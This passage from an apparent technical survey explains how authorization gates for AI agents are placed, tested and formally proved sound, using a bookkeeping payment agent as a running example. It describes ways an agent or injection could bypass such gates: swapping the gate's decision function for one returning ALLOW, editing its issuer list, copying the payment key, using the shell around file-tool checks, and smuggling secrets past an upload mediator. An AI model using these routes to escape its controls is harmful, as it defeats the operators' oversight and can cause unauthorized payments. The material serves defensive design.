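Gates that accept the same grants have to share the record of used grants, so a local copy can't replace it. The accounts service can remove the need for sharing by naming one gate in each grant, but if that gate fails, no other gate can accept the grant.

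For jobs where inaction is dangerous, the issuer can sign emergency permissions in advance. These are ordinary grants with long validity windows and very narrow terms, such as "freeze outgoing payments, once". When the main gate is down, a small backup gate can check them with a pinned key and its own clock, and alert a person whenever the agent uses one. It still denies everything else. This is much safer than a general switch to fail-open, which Uchibeke's specification permits during development and migration provided the log records it.

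An attacker may cause an outage to make emergency permissions usable, so these permissions should cover only actions whose misuse the company could tolerate. Freezing payments for an hour is annoying but reversible, so it qualifies. An emergency permission to send money would give the attacker a reason to take down the gate. If no action is tolerable, a person should handle the emergency without the agent.

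### Testing with deliberate faults

Error paths rarely run in normal use, so a fail-open defect can go unnoticed for a long time. Fault injection exposes it by breaking something on purpose. In Anthropic's example for Claude Code, a user configures a hook whose script doesn't exist, then asks the agent to list the files in a folder. Claude Code blocks the command and reports the missing script if onFailure is set to "block", but lists the files without that setting.

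A fuller set of tests would reproduce every row of the table at the start of this section by cutting calls off halfway, stopping the policy service, delaying answers beyond the time limit and setting the clock to zero. Each test should check whether a simulated bank received a request, because a gate can return "deny" and the call can still go through. For example, EPIC28's test for the LangChain defect sends a forbidden call through LangChain's real code for running tools and confirms that the tool never starts. A test that replaced LangChain with a stand-in would have missed the defect. The set also needs some valid calls with nothing broken, because a gate that denied everything would pass all the other tests.

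Sigdel and Baral choose their faults with fixed random seeds, so anyone can repeat a run exactly. Their harsher setting makes 10% of most tool calls time out and leaves 5% of writes incomplete. These faults affect only the tools, but a tester could use the same method on the gate's own services.

The tests need to run again after every update to the agent product. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a Cursor user reports that an empty answer from a hook allowed an action before an update and blocked it afterward. That change interrupted work, but the reverse change would let unchecked actions run without any visible sign. In another report, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user had set failClosed to true and confirmed by hand that the hook's script returned "deny". Cursor's command-line version still ran the tools, apparently because it never started the hook.

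## Where the gate runs and how other routes to the tools are closed

Even a gate with correct checks and careful error handling gives no protection if the agent can rewrite it or pay the bank without going through it. Anderson's first two requirements, that a monitor be tamperproof and always invoked, therefore depend on where the gate runs and which other routes lead to the tools. The table compares five placements, assuming the agent can run code on its own machine, for example through a shell tool.

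| Placement | What the agent's code could read or change | What the gate can see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback inside the agent's process | The gate's code, settings and keys | The call, the conversation and earlier results | Almost no delay |
| Separate process or proxy on the same machine | Much of the gate under the same user account; little under another account or in another container | The calls that pass through it and, for a proxy, the results | Up to a few milliseconds per call |
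| Service on another machine | Only the requests it sends and the answers it gets | Whatever the agent's software sends | A network round trip, and no tool calls when the network is down |
| Operating-system kernel | Nothing, unless it gains administrator rights | Programs, files and network connections, but not the task | Slower system calls, and rules that are harder to write |
| The tool's own server | Nothing | Every request to that tool, but not the agent's task | Only the server's operator can add checks |

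### Why an in-process gate is not tamperproof

A gate inside the agent's process can be good enough if the bookkeeping agent's only tool is payments.transfer. The model produces text, and the framework turns it into a call. An injection can make the model request a bad payment, but it can't alter the function that refuses the request. The Open Agent Passport relies on this arrangement, and Uchibeke acknowledges that an attacker who controls the framework's runtime can bypass the hook entirely.

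Now suppose the company adds a tool that runs Python code, so that the agent can tidy up spreadsheets, and the framework runs this code in its own process. The gate's protection then fails in four steps:

1. The agent's code shares memory with the gate.
2. Python lets code replace a function while the program is running, so one line can swap the gate's decision function for one that always returns ALLOW.
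3. The code can also open any file that the process can open. If the list of accepted issuers is in a file that the process can write to, the code can add an attacker's key to it.
4. If the process holds the payment key, the code can copy it and contact the bank directly. The gate then never receives a call to check.

Steps 2 and 3 break tamper-resistance, and step 4 breaks complete mediation. The attacker can do all this by getting the model to run a few lines of code, without forging a signature or finding a bug in the gate.

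Agenra shows how hard it is to draw a boundary inside a Python program. Its agent refers to stored values through Python objects that it can't forge through the intended interface, but Shivakumar and colleagues note that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. They keep the quotas and approvals in a separate, long-running process written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. However, Python still translates the policy, forwards each call to the Lean process and then runs the tool, so code that took over the Python side could run the tool without the Lean process checking the call. The code that runs the tool therefore has to move out of the Python process too.

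Some commercial products also run the gate inside the agent's process. Microsoft describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation" (quoted in Zou, Guo and colleagues, *AgentKernel*, 2026), and the toolkit's policy engine shares one process with the agents. This design is reasonable for agents that can't run code, but it can't contain an agent that can.

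### A separate process or proxy on the same machine

A shell tool normally starts a new process with its own memory, so a command can't directly overwrite a function in the gate. But the command usually runs under the same user account as the agent. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that a coding agent, by default, runs whatever its model outputs with that user's full authority. If the gate also runs under this account, the command could stop it, edit its policy file or replace its program before the next start. On Linux, the command could usually read the environment variables that the gate started with, where many developers keep keys. Depending on system settings, it might also be able to attach a debugger and change the gate's memory.

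The same researchers tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that access checks are built into individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. A gate that checks only some tools has the same weakness.

An operator can protect a local gate by running it under a separate account that owns its files, or in a separate container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes). *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) puts the untrusted tools in a container and keeps the agent and the monitor outside it. If a developer instead runs the tools directly on a shared machine, the monitor's rules have to deny access to the monitor itself. This is more fragile because one missing rule could expose the monitor.

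Unlike a process that only answers yes or no, a proxy sits between the agent and the tool's server and forwards the requests itself. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a proxy that also filters the server's answers. If the bookkeeping agent asks for the supplier register, such a proxy could return the names and leave out the bank details. The proxy gets the calling agent's identity from the platform, not from the call's arguments, so an agent can't pick a more generous policy by giving another name.

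A proxy can interpret only the requests its developers have described. In this design, a connector translates each call into an action, a resource and a set of fields. If the connector leaves out an operation, the proxy must deny it, or the operation will escape the policy. Removing the operation from the agent's list of tools doesn't block it if the server still accepts it. Filtering can also reveal something about what it hides. In one trial, an agent used the number of rows returned as a clue to protected information.

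### A service on another machine

An attacker who gains administrator rights on the agent's machine can usually defeat a gate that runs there, which is the main reason to move the gate to another machine. Kodathala's aiAuthZ keeps the policy, the users' keys and the record of used nonces on a host for which the agent has no credentials. An intruder on the agent's machine can still send calls in the agent's name, but can't change the rules that apply to them.

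The remote gate can check only the calls that the agent's software sends to it. Kodathala tested two agent products with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gate, so no rule on the gate could have stopped it. Kodathala requires operators to disable the overlapping tools, and supplies a program that checks for them and a configuration that blocks the agent's other outgoing traffic.

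By default, aiAuthZ only returns a verdict, and the agent's software runs the tool. An optional component on the gateway's side can forward permitted calls instead. This option is much safer for payments, because a compromised agent that runs the tool itself could receive "deny" and pay anyway.

### The operating-system kernel

A tool can do more than its call shows. In an example from Joos and Pradel, an attacker supplies a tool named validate_patch, which checks a software patch as described but also deletes a system file that holds the passwords of user groups. The tool call looks harmless, so a gate that reads it cannot detect the deletion.

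AgentBouncer intercepts the tool's system calls before the kernel carries them out. When an attack tried to delete a file, AgentBouncer denied the deletion and allowed the other calls, so the agent finished its task. Another monitor observed the same events and killed the process when it detected the attack, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer uses fixed rules for common requests and a language model for the others, so it isn't a deterministic gate. This adds an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task.

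*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces fixed rules inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, a mechanism for loading small, restricted programs into a running kernel. One of its rules blocks "git commit", which saves a version of the code, unless the project's tests have passed. The rule also applies when a script that the agent wrote earlier runs the commit, which a gate on tool calls would miss. ActPlane slowed typical agent work by 1.9%, and compiling the Linux kernel, which involves many system calls, by 8.4%.

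The agent can add rules to restrict itself, but it can't weaken the rules that a privileged process loaded before the agent started. The trusted computing base consists of those earlier rules and the enforcement code in the kernel. An agent could evade a rule that matches a program's name, for example by writing its own version of Git under another name. ActPlane would still detect that program's file writes and network connections, so a rule about those could stop it.

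Like any sandbox, the kernel has a poor view of what an action means. When the agent makes a payment over an encrypted connection, the kernel sees the bank's address but not the amount. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, set out what a check on the tool call and a sandbox can each see:

| Action | Check on the tool call | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the call | The file that the path leads to |
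| Write a file | The path in the call | Whether that location is writable |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the content | The destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and network it may use |

The first row matters when a path is misleading. An agent could create a link named notes.txt that leads to the payroll file and then ask to read notes.txt. The check on the call would be applied only to the name notes.txt, but the sandbox would detect that the file being opened is the payroll file. In the third row, only the check on the call can detect that a request contains a secret.

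Kernel rules also need details that the kernel doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues collected the instructions for agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that software could check by observing the system. Only 26% were complete as written. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, can't become a kernel rule until someone specifies which command runs the tests. ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details, but a rule the agent writes for itself protects only against its own mistakes, because a hijacked agent could write a useless one.

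Kairos, the monitor that holds uncertain effects until it has more evidence, encloses the whole agent in a virtual machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all leave this machine as file or network operations. The monitor decrypts web traffic, so unlike a kernel filter it can read the content of a request. Hempel and colleagues assume that the virtual machine has no other exits, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the company that supplies the model doesn't help the attacker. They need the last assumption because the agent has to send unchecked text to the model.

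### The tool's own server

Every payment has to pass through the bank's server, whichever program sends it, and the agent's code can't change that server, so a gate there is the hardest to bypass. But Millstone and colleagues point out that such a server can check what a credential allows, not what the current task requires. If the company's credential can pay any supplier, the server treats a payment to S-377 as just as valid as one to S-104.

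Existing standards allow an access token to carry finer limits, such as a single account or a maximum amount. These limits help only if the service that issues the token has information about the task and the tool's server enforces them. A company that runs the server can meet both conditions by requiring a signed grant with every request and checking it on the server. With an outside bank, the company can usually set only the controls the bank offers, such as a daily maximum or a list of approved recipients. These controls are still worth setting because they apply even if someone takes over the gate.

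### Keeping the key away from the agent

A company can make the other routes to the bank useless instead of trying to find and block them all. Under credential custody, only the gate, or an executor that follows the gate's decisions, holds the key that the tool's server accepts. The executor is the program that carries out approved calls, such as the payment software in the bookkeeping example. The agent sends its proposed call to the gate. If the gate allows the call, the executor adds the key and sends the payment. If the agent contacts the bank directly, the bank rejects the request because it has no valid key.

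Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, use this rule to support a formal claim that every change appears in the audit record before it takes effect. Their design has separate components for planning, deciding, acting and recording, and only the acting component holds credentials that can change anything. If another component also held such credentials, it might make a change without recording it. With a single holder, the claim depends only on whether that component records its actions and whether its credentials stay secret. Rhodes and Kang treat a leaked credential as a deployment failure, which cryptography in the record cannot rule out.

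EPIC28 calls credential custody the strongest way to deploy Raucle. Kodathala's gateway includes a broker for the same purpose, and agents refer to a secret only by its name. The gateway should use the secret itself rather than send it to the agent's machine after approving a call. Otherwise, the agent could keep the secret and make other calls without approval.

A company that adopts custody for an existing agent also has to find copies of the old key, which may remain in a settings file, the shell's history or a browser that is still logged in to the bank. Having the bank cancel the old key and issue a new one to the executor is safer. If the agent still needs a key to read the account balance, the bank must not accept that key for payments.

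Custody does not restrict actions that need no key, such as deleting a local file or posting data to a public website. It also collects keys in one place, so an intruder who takes over the executor can do everything those keys permit.

### SoundGate's ladder

SoundGate doesn't hold the tools' keys, so it depends on every tool calling it before acting. Khan describes several ways to ensure this, from coding discipline to kernel-enforced limits.

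| Route | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | The developer puts each tool's action inside a function that asks the gate first | Any tool that the developer forgets to wrap |
| Linter | A program searches the code for actions outside the wrapper | Calls that the program selects while running, and code inside other companies' libraries |
| Separate network namespace | The tool gets its own view of the network, in which it can reach only the gate | Files, local messages between programs, and shared memory |
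| Kernel filter on connections | eBPF programs refuse all network traffic from the tool except to the gate | The same three channels |
| Limits on other system calls | The kernel also refuses file writes, local connections and shared memory | Any channel the operator leaves unrestricted, and flaws in the kernel |

The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every place in a large program that needs it can take much longer than writing it. If a developer misses one, the tool runs without being checked and nobody notices, so this approach fails open. Under either network limit, the same tool gets an error the first time it tries to connect to anything except the gate, so the mistake causes a broken tool instead of an unauthorized payment.

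Khan recommends the kernel filter where the system supports it, because it doesn't require a separate network. The last row uses seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls. In a test, a tool without this limit could write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory, but with it the tool could do none of these. Many tools have to write some files, so Khan adds Landlock, another Linux feature that permits writing only in chosen folders.

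SoundGate returns a verdict and leaves the tool to act, but under these limits the tool can reach only the gate, so it can't contact the bank even after approval. A real payment system therefore needs an executor outside the restricted network to send approved payments. If this executor also holds the payment key, the company has both protections. An agent that uses a model over the internet also needs a connection to the model's provider. Khan's tests in the restricted network didn't need one because they used scripted plans instead of live models.

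Any route the company opens for legitimate work needs the same checks as a tool call. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report from a sandbox without network access. The sandbox prevented all the harm their attacks attempted, but it also blocked genuine uploads, so only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. They then added a mediator outside the sandbox that sent requests to approved services. The uploads worked again, but so did the attacks, because an injection could add a secret to a report and the mediator checked only the destination.

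The researchers next made the mediator refuse any request that contained a complete line from a secret file. Two attacks got past this by sending the secret value without the label at the start of its line. In a small follow-up, the researchers allowed only the exact text that the task was supposed to publish. This stopped the attack but also rejected harmless reports over formatting differences, until they made the comparison ignore those differences. The tests were few and used one model, but the flaw in the earlier rule doesn't depend on the model, because the rule checks only for complete lines.

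### Speed and context

The main arguments for staying in the process are speed and context. Published speeds are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| System | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport, cloud service | 53 ms (median) | Work on the company's servers, without the network trip to them |
| Open Agent Passport, local | 174 ms (median) | A decision on the agent's machine, including the start of a Python process |
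| SoundGate, in customer-service tasks | 1.1 ms (median) | Submitting, approving and releasing one write |
| SoundGate, local connection | 0.053 ms (median) | One request and reply between a Python program and the gate |
| SoundGate, in process | 0.0003 ms | The decision alone |
| Raucle | 0.069 ms (median) | The gate's decision on a grant that nobody has delegated |
| aiAuthZ | At most 0.03 ms | The gateway's decision |
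| Kairos | 1.9 ms and 1.2 ms | Each file operation and each network request |
| Proof of Execution | 2.7 ms | All added work in a minimal task, in an early prototype |

Khan's three figures show most clearly how much delay comes from running the gate outside the agent's process, because they all come from the same gate. The local connection takes about 180 times as long as the decision, but the total is still about 0.05 milliseconds. Even the full 1.1 milliseconds is negligible next to the time a model needs to propose a call. Khan also offers a version that runs inside the agent's process and describes it as trading isolation for speed, which is a bad trade for payments.

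The Open Agent Passport's local version could avoid much of its delay by keeping its Python process running between decisions, as Agenra does with its Lean process. Registering a task with the Lean process takes about 22 milliseconds. A workflow of three to five calls then takes 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, including the tools' running time. A version of Agenra written only in Python takes roughly half as long.

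Uchibeke attributes only about 15 of the cloud service's 53 milliseconds to evaluating the policy. Looking up the passport takes about 20, signing the decision 10 and handling the web request 8. The time the request spends on the network is extra. It is also extra for aiAuthZ, where a trip to another machine would normally take longer than the 0.03 milliseconds reported for the check.

Access to context is a stronger reason to run the gate inside the agent's process. There it can read the user's request, the conversation and every earlier tool result directly, and some policies need this information. The Agentic Reference Monitor, which Chinaei designed to stop agents from leaking what they learn from refusals, records where each tool-call argument came from and marks the first call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it. It evaluates its rules in less than a millisecond. But Chinaei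 assumes that the attacker can't modify the monitor, and inside the agent's process this holds only if the agent can't run code there.

An outside gate can collect the same history if every tool result passes through it, as with Millstone and colleagues' proxy. The gate shouldn't rely on the agent to report the history, because a hijacked agent could leave out the web page that misled it.

A company can also use both placements. A small check inside the agent's process can catch ordinary mistakes, such as a payment over the limit, and explain them to the model at once. The outside gate then repeats every check, and only its executor holds the payment key. If the agent disables the inner check, it no longer gets those explanations, and it still can't make a payment without going through the outside gate.

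## The soundness theorem and its machine-checked versions

The soundness theorem combines the checks, the link between check and call, the error handling and the placement of the gate into one guarantee that no call runs unless a valid grant covers it. The theorem holds for every call a model could propose, whatever text the model has processed. Testing can't establish this, because a test covers only the attacks somebody thought of.

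### The theorem and its premises

Let I be the gate's list of accepted issuers. If a call c runs, there is a grant g, and a time t at which the gate checked c, such that:

- an issuer in I signed g
- g was valid at time t
- c uses the tool named in g, and its arguments meet every constraint in g

In symbols, with ⇒ for "implies", ∃ for "there exists", ∧ for "and" and ⊨ for "meets":

executed(c) ⇒ ∃ g, t: issuer(g) ∈ I ∧ signed(issuer(g), g) ∧ start(g) ≤ t < expiry(g) ∧ tool(c) = tool(g) ∧ args(c) ⊨ constraints(g)

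For call A in the bookkeeping example, g is grant G-7731 and t is 09:05. Call B, the payment to S-377, can't run because no such grant exists for it.

The theorem has five premises:

- **Complete mediation.** Every call that runs went to the gate first, and the gate returned allow.
- **A correct and untampered gate.** The gate returns allow only if every check succeeds, and each check computes what it should.
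- **Execution of the checked call.** The executor runs exactly the call that the gate allowed.
- **Secret keys.** Nobody except an issuer can sign with that issuer's private key.
- **A correct clock.** The time the gate reads is the true time.

None of the theorem's assumptions concerns the model, so the theorem still holds if an attacker controls everything the model writes. A company can also switch models without proving the theorem again.

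A gate that denied every call would satisfy the theorem. Designers therefore often also prove completeness, meaning that the gate allows every call that passes all the checks.

### The proof

The first step uses the structure of the gate. If a call c ran, then by complete mediation the gate had already returned allow, and by the third premise the call it allowed was c. A correct fail-closed gate returns allow only after every check has succeeded. So there was a grant g whose issuer is on the list, whose window contains the clock reading t, whose tool and constraints match c, and whose signature verified under the issuer's public key. This proves every part of the theorem except that the issuer made the signature, which verification alone does not establish.

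The second step fills that gap. Suppose the issuer never signed g. In many designs the issuer signs a hash of the grant, so the gate verified a signature on H(g). If the issuer never signed anything with that hash, somebody made a valid signature without the private key, which is a forgery. If the issuer did sign a different grant with the same hash, somebody has found a hash collision. The theorem can therefore fail only if one of these happens:

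Pr[failure] ≤ Pr[forgery] + Pr[collision]

Cryptographers assume that Ed25519 forgeries and SHA-256 collisions are rare because both schemes have withstood many years of attempts to break them, but nobody has proved it. Both schemes are designed so that an ordinary computer would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to produce one.

The second step also requires different grants to have different encodings. If "at most 500" and "at most 5,000" could produce the same bytes, an attacker could swap one grant for the other without a forgery or a collision.

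For a delegated grant, the same argument applies to each signature in the chain, and attenuation ensures that the call also meets the original grant's terms. Someone who steals an agent's key can make valid signatures, but can pass on only the authority the agent already had.

### The AuthGuard-R game

Cryptographers define "probability of failure" precisely with a game between an attacker and a referee, called the challenger. The attacker's probability of winning is called its advantage. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses such a game to prove the theorem for robots controlled by a language model. The grant is a signed mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, the limits and an expiry time. In the paper's example, a hospital robot is carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 when it reads a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The new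 route is physically safe, so a safety check would accept it, but the gate refuses it because the signed destination is Station 101.

The game has three stages:

1. The challenger creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any missions it likes. This represents an attacker who has seen, and even influenced, many genuine missions.
3. The attacker submits a mission, an action, a robot state and a time.

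The attacker wins if the gate accepts and either the challenger never signed that mission or the mission doesn't permit that action in that state at that time.

An attacker who gets an unsigned mission accepted has produced a forgery or a collision, as in the second step above. Chepuri and Srivastava make this rigorous with a reduction that turns any such attacker into a program that breaks the signature scheme or the hash function. If no efficient program can do that, no efficient attacker can win this way. They rule out the other way of winning by assuming that the policy checker is correct. This assumption excludes bugs like Raucle's, which let calls with missing arguments through and would let an attacker win the game.

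In the game, the attacker also chooses the time. The proof therefore shows that the gate decides correctly for the time it receives, and the clock's accuracy is a separate assumption.

### Reuse and the SUDP game

The theorem concerns one call at a time, so it would still hold if call A ran twice under its single-use grant. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, include reuse in their game. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol is a form of credential custody. A component called the custodian holds the user's passwords and keys, and the agent can only propose operations. For each proposal, the custodian issues a random token r. If the user approves the operation o, the user's device signs

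β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where ‖ means joining two strings. The signature is good only for that operation and that token, and the custodian accepts each token once.

The attacker controls the agent and almost the whole network, and the simulated user approves everything it asks for. It wins if the custodian does any of the following:

- accepts a grant that the user's device never signed for that operation and token
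- accepts two grants with the same token
- runs an operation after the grant's expiry or more often than the grant allows

Yu and colleagues prove that the attacker's advantage is at most

N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ

Here ε_sig is the probability of forging a signature for one particular key. The factor N, the number of keys the user has enrolled, appears because the reduction must guess in advance which key the attacker will forge for. The second term, ε_cr, is the probability of finding a collision. The last term bounds the probability that two of q random λ-bit tokens are the same. For a billion requests and 128-bit tokens, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

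The third way of winning the game adds nothing to the bound, because the game defines the custodian as enforcing expiry and counting uses correctly. As in AuthGuard-R, the proof covers the cryptography but assumes that this bookkeeping is correct.

The protocol also requires three conditions outside the cryptography. The signed operation must include every field that affects the outcome, the user's device must display exactly what it signs, and the custodian must perform exactly what the user signed. A payment that omitted its currency would break the first condition, even with a valid signature.

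A further result supports complete mediation. Yu and colleagues prove that the agent never receives the stored secret, or anything it could use to recover the secret, unless the user approves handing it over or a service's reply contains it. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it is using the secret can still steal the secret, so Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian on hardware that protects its memory.

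### Bounds that include deployment failures

Rhodes and Kang define their game over the record of an execution. The attacker wins by producing a record that passes every check although the real execution broke a guarantee, for instance because a denied action had an effect. Their bound has terms for forgeries and collisions, plus three others:

ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Longer keys don't reduce the probability that an effect is missing from the record, that an undeclared input influenced a step, or that the recorder's clock ran backwards. If the probability of a missing effect were one in 10,000, it would be far larger than every cryptographic term.

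Including such failures in the bound shows readers where the risk lies, which a separate list of assumptions can hide. But Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three terms. Their bound also has no term for theft of the gate's signing key, which they assume doesn't happen.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, measured terms of this kind. They study agents that act on screenshots and documents, where a model may misread an invoice and then act on the mistake. Their gate ignores the model's account of what is on the screen. It requires certificates from separate verifiers, such as a text-recognition program that confirms the value of a field. The probability that an unsupported claim by the model turns a refusal into an allow is at most

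δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

The first term is the chance that the gate's list of required facts leaves out an important one, and the second is the chance that something bypasses the gate. The sum adds up, for each unsupported fact, the chance that a verifier certifies it.

At first, 15% of the attacks on the verifiers got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did. Zero in 1,700 is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.22%, which is vastly higher than the probability of a forged signature. The lists of required facts for 12 tools initially contained only 46% of the facts they should have, and reached 100% after automated repairs and an expert's review.

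Requiring several verifiers to agree can reduce the error rate. Two verifiers that each fail 5% of the time would both fail in 0.25% of cases if their errors were independent. But an attacker who controls the page's code and appearance can deceive both at once, so Zhang and colleagues also had to harden each verifier.

### What breaks without each premise

The table shows how an unauthorized payment could happen if one premise fails and the others hold.

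| Premise that fails | Example | Result | Entry in the gate's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | A script contacts the bank with a copied payment key | A payment without a grant | None |
| Correct gate | The gate checks expiry only when it first receives the grant | A payment under an expired grant | An ordinary allow |
| Untampered gate | The agent's code replaces the decision function | Any payment the attacker wants | Whatever the attacker's code writes |
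| Execution of the checked call | The gate reads the amount "1.250" as 1.25 and the payment software reads it as 1,250 | A payment of 1,250 euros under a limit of 500 | An allow for 1.25 euros |
| Secret keys | A thief copies the accounts service's private key | Any payment the thief writes a grant for | An ordinary allow |
| Correct clock | The gate's clock is a day slow | A payment under an unused grant from yesterday | An ordinary allow with the wrong time |

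None of these failures produces an error message. To detect them, the company has to compare the log with a record the gate doesn't control, such as the bank statement or the accounts service's list of the grants it signed.

The gate can't turn these premises into further checks either. Rhodes and Kang show the same limit for their records. For each check, they describe a small system with a failure that the check is meant to prevent. In one, the recorder lets somebody replace an old event and create a new seal for it, so the history is false. In their last example, a step reads an undeclared input and replaying the record gives a different result, but the record passes every check. No program can find the missing input by examining the record, so they had to make it a premise that every input is declared.

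Protection against reuse depends on the gate's records. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that the probability of a successful replay is exactly zero if the gate has a correct and permanent list of completed missions. Suppose the bookkeeping gate's database crashes at 09:07, and an operator restores a copy from 09:04. Grant G-7731, which was used for call A at 09:05, looks unused and doesn't expire until 09:15. Its signature is also genuine, so a second payment would pass every check. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest storage that survives crashes, a counter that can't go down, or a checkpoint on another machine. For short-lived grants, an operator could also have the restored gate refuse every grant signed before the restart.

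The proof also depends on the software that translates a model's output into a standard form before the gate checks it. If that software gives two different tool calls the same standard form, the gate may approve one while the robot carries out the other. The gate can also approve a forbidden action when its information about the physical world is wrong. For example, if a robot is in Room 103 but its sensors report Room 101, the gate may permit an action that is allowed only in Room 101.

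### Is the theorem trivial?

One can object that the theorem is circular, since it assumes that the gate enforces its checks and then concludes the same thing. Bhattarai and Vu's version comes close to this. It states that if the authorization function is correct and every action passes through it, no model output can cause a denied action to run. They give no proof, and the statement hardly needs one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate's basic guarantee follows from the gate's definition and doesn't describe a deployed system. Rhodes and Kang say that the substance of their proof is in the choice of assumptions. They call the rest "essentially a union bound", meaning that they add up the probabilities of the separate failures.

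The objection holds for the first step of the proof if the gate's correctness is assumed. But trying to prove the theorem for a particular design can show that this assumption is false. For example, the printed algorithm for the Open Agent Passport lacks the signature and expiry checks. The first step needs both, so anyone attempting the proof gets stuck there and learns which checks are missing.

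Developers can also prove that a gate's actual program is correct instead of assuming it. Khan, who built SoundGate, answers the objection by pointing out that verification exposed two real bugs, which could not have existed if the program were correct by definition.

### Proofs about the running code: Agenra

Several gates use Lean for this purpose, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A developer writes the gate's logic, the claim about it and the proof in one language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. Lean also lets a developer mark an unfinished proof with "sorry" and continue, so a careful project has to reject any result that depends on an unfinished proof, as Agenra's build does.

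Lean functions make Agenra's live decisions, and many of the proofs are about those same functions. Shivakumar and colleagues prove properties of how the core assigns calls to permissions, charges quotas before the tool starts and uses up approvals. They combine such properties in a theorem about calls that need a reviewer's approval. Every such call that reaches its tool has passed the ordinary policy and used up an approval for exactly that operation and those arguments, issued earlier in the same task. Each approval permits at most one call, even if the tool fails. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the start, when there are no approvals, and no later event, such as an allow, a denial or a tool failure, can make it false.

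Agenra stores approvals in the monitor's own memory, so this theorem needs no assumption about signatures. The Lean core compares the approved call with the proposed one field by field. An alternative version in Python compares hashes, so it needs the assumption that nobody finds a collision.

The Lean proofs support the premise that the gate is correct, but they do not cover the Python code. Complete mediation still depends on that code, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that it must run exactly the call that Lean checked. Soundness also requires that the tools do only what their declarations state.

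Lean can also check changes to a policy, which are easy to get wrong when permissions can be used up. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has two single-use permissions, the first for S-118 and the second for S-104. It can pay S-104 and then S-118. Now someone widens the first permission to cover both suppliers. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so the payment to S-104 uses up the widened one, and the payment to S-118 fails. The agent can also now pay S-104 twice, which the old policy ruled out.

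Shivakumar and colleagues prove that some policy changes, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions when no single call could use both, never block a sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. For other changes, Python code generates a candidate relation between the old and new counters, and Lean checks that every charge possible under the old policy has a counterpart under the new one. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, the method approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke some of it. Approval doesn't mean that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves all existing work but also permits a second email.

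For questions that these methods can't settle, Agenra has an analyzer that tries every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, using possible tool results that the developer supplies. A Lean proof shows that the search misses nothing within that model. If the search finds no violation, the analyzer also looks for a sequence that completes the user's task. If there isn't one, it labels the result "vacuous", because a policy that prevents all useful work is trivially safe.

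### Checking a gate against a separate specification: LeanGuard

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) define the meaning of a policy twice, because a proof that a program does what its own code describes would be worthless. One definition is the program that evaluates rules at runtime. The other is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the customer confirmed this exchange earlier". They prove that the two give the same answer for every history. If a programmer had confused "at some earlier time" with "at the previous step" in the evaluator, the proof would have failed.

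LeanGuard's rules come in three kinds, and its decision combines them:

allow ⇔ at least one permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no forbid holds ∧ no check caused an error

The last condition prevents negation from turning missing data into permission. If a fraud list fails to load, a carelessly written program might treat "the supplier is on the list" as false, so the rule that forbids the payment doesn't apply. LeanGuard avoids this by treating an error as different from false. Its equivalence proof covers this condition too.

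Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so the proofs add no work to individual calls. The resulting guarantee holds if the software that describes the environment to the gate reports it correctly and every call with consequences passes through the gate.

The policy also has to express what the company wants. For a customer-service benchmark, Sankar and colleagues turned written policies into 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. An AI tool drafted the definitions and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of the written policies that a gate can enforce. LeanGuard blocked every call that the Lean policy denied. A model acting as judge still found breaches of the written policy in 5.6% of episodes, compared with 9.7% without the gate. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but some of the remaining breaches probably come from requirements that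 the Lean policy leaves out.

Sankar and colleagues also use Lean to correct denied calls. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend another 70, Lean can suggest 40 instead and prove that the policy allows it, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Among recorded denials, Lean repaired 88 of the 252 calls with unacceptable argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The live system doesn't use these repairs yet. It would have to check a repaired call again before running it, because the proof applies only to the state in which Lean found the repair.

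### Partial proofs: SoundGate, Tether and Raucle

SoundGate's verified core decides only when to hold, release or refuse an effect, so its proofs support a different guarantee from the theorem above: an effect that needs a person's approval doesn't happen before the approval. They can't establish that every tool calls SoundGate before acting.

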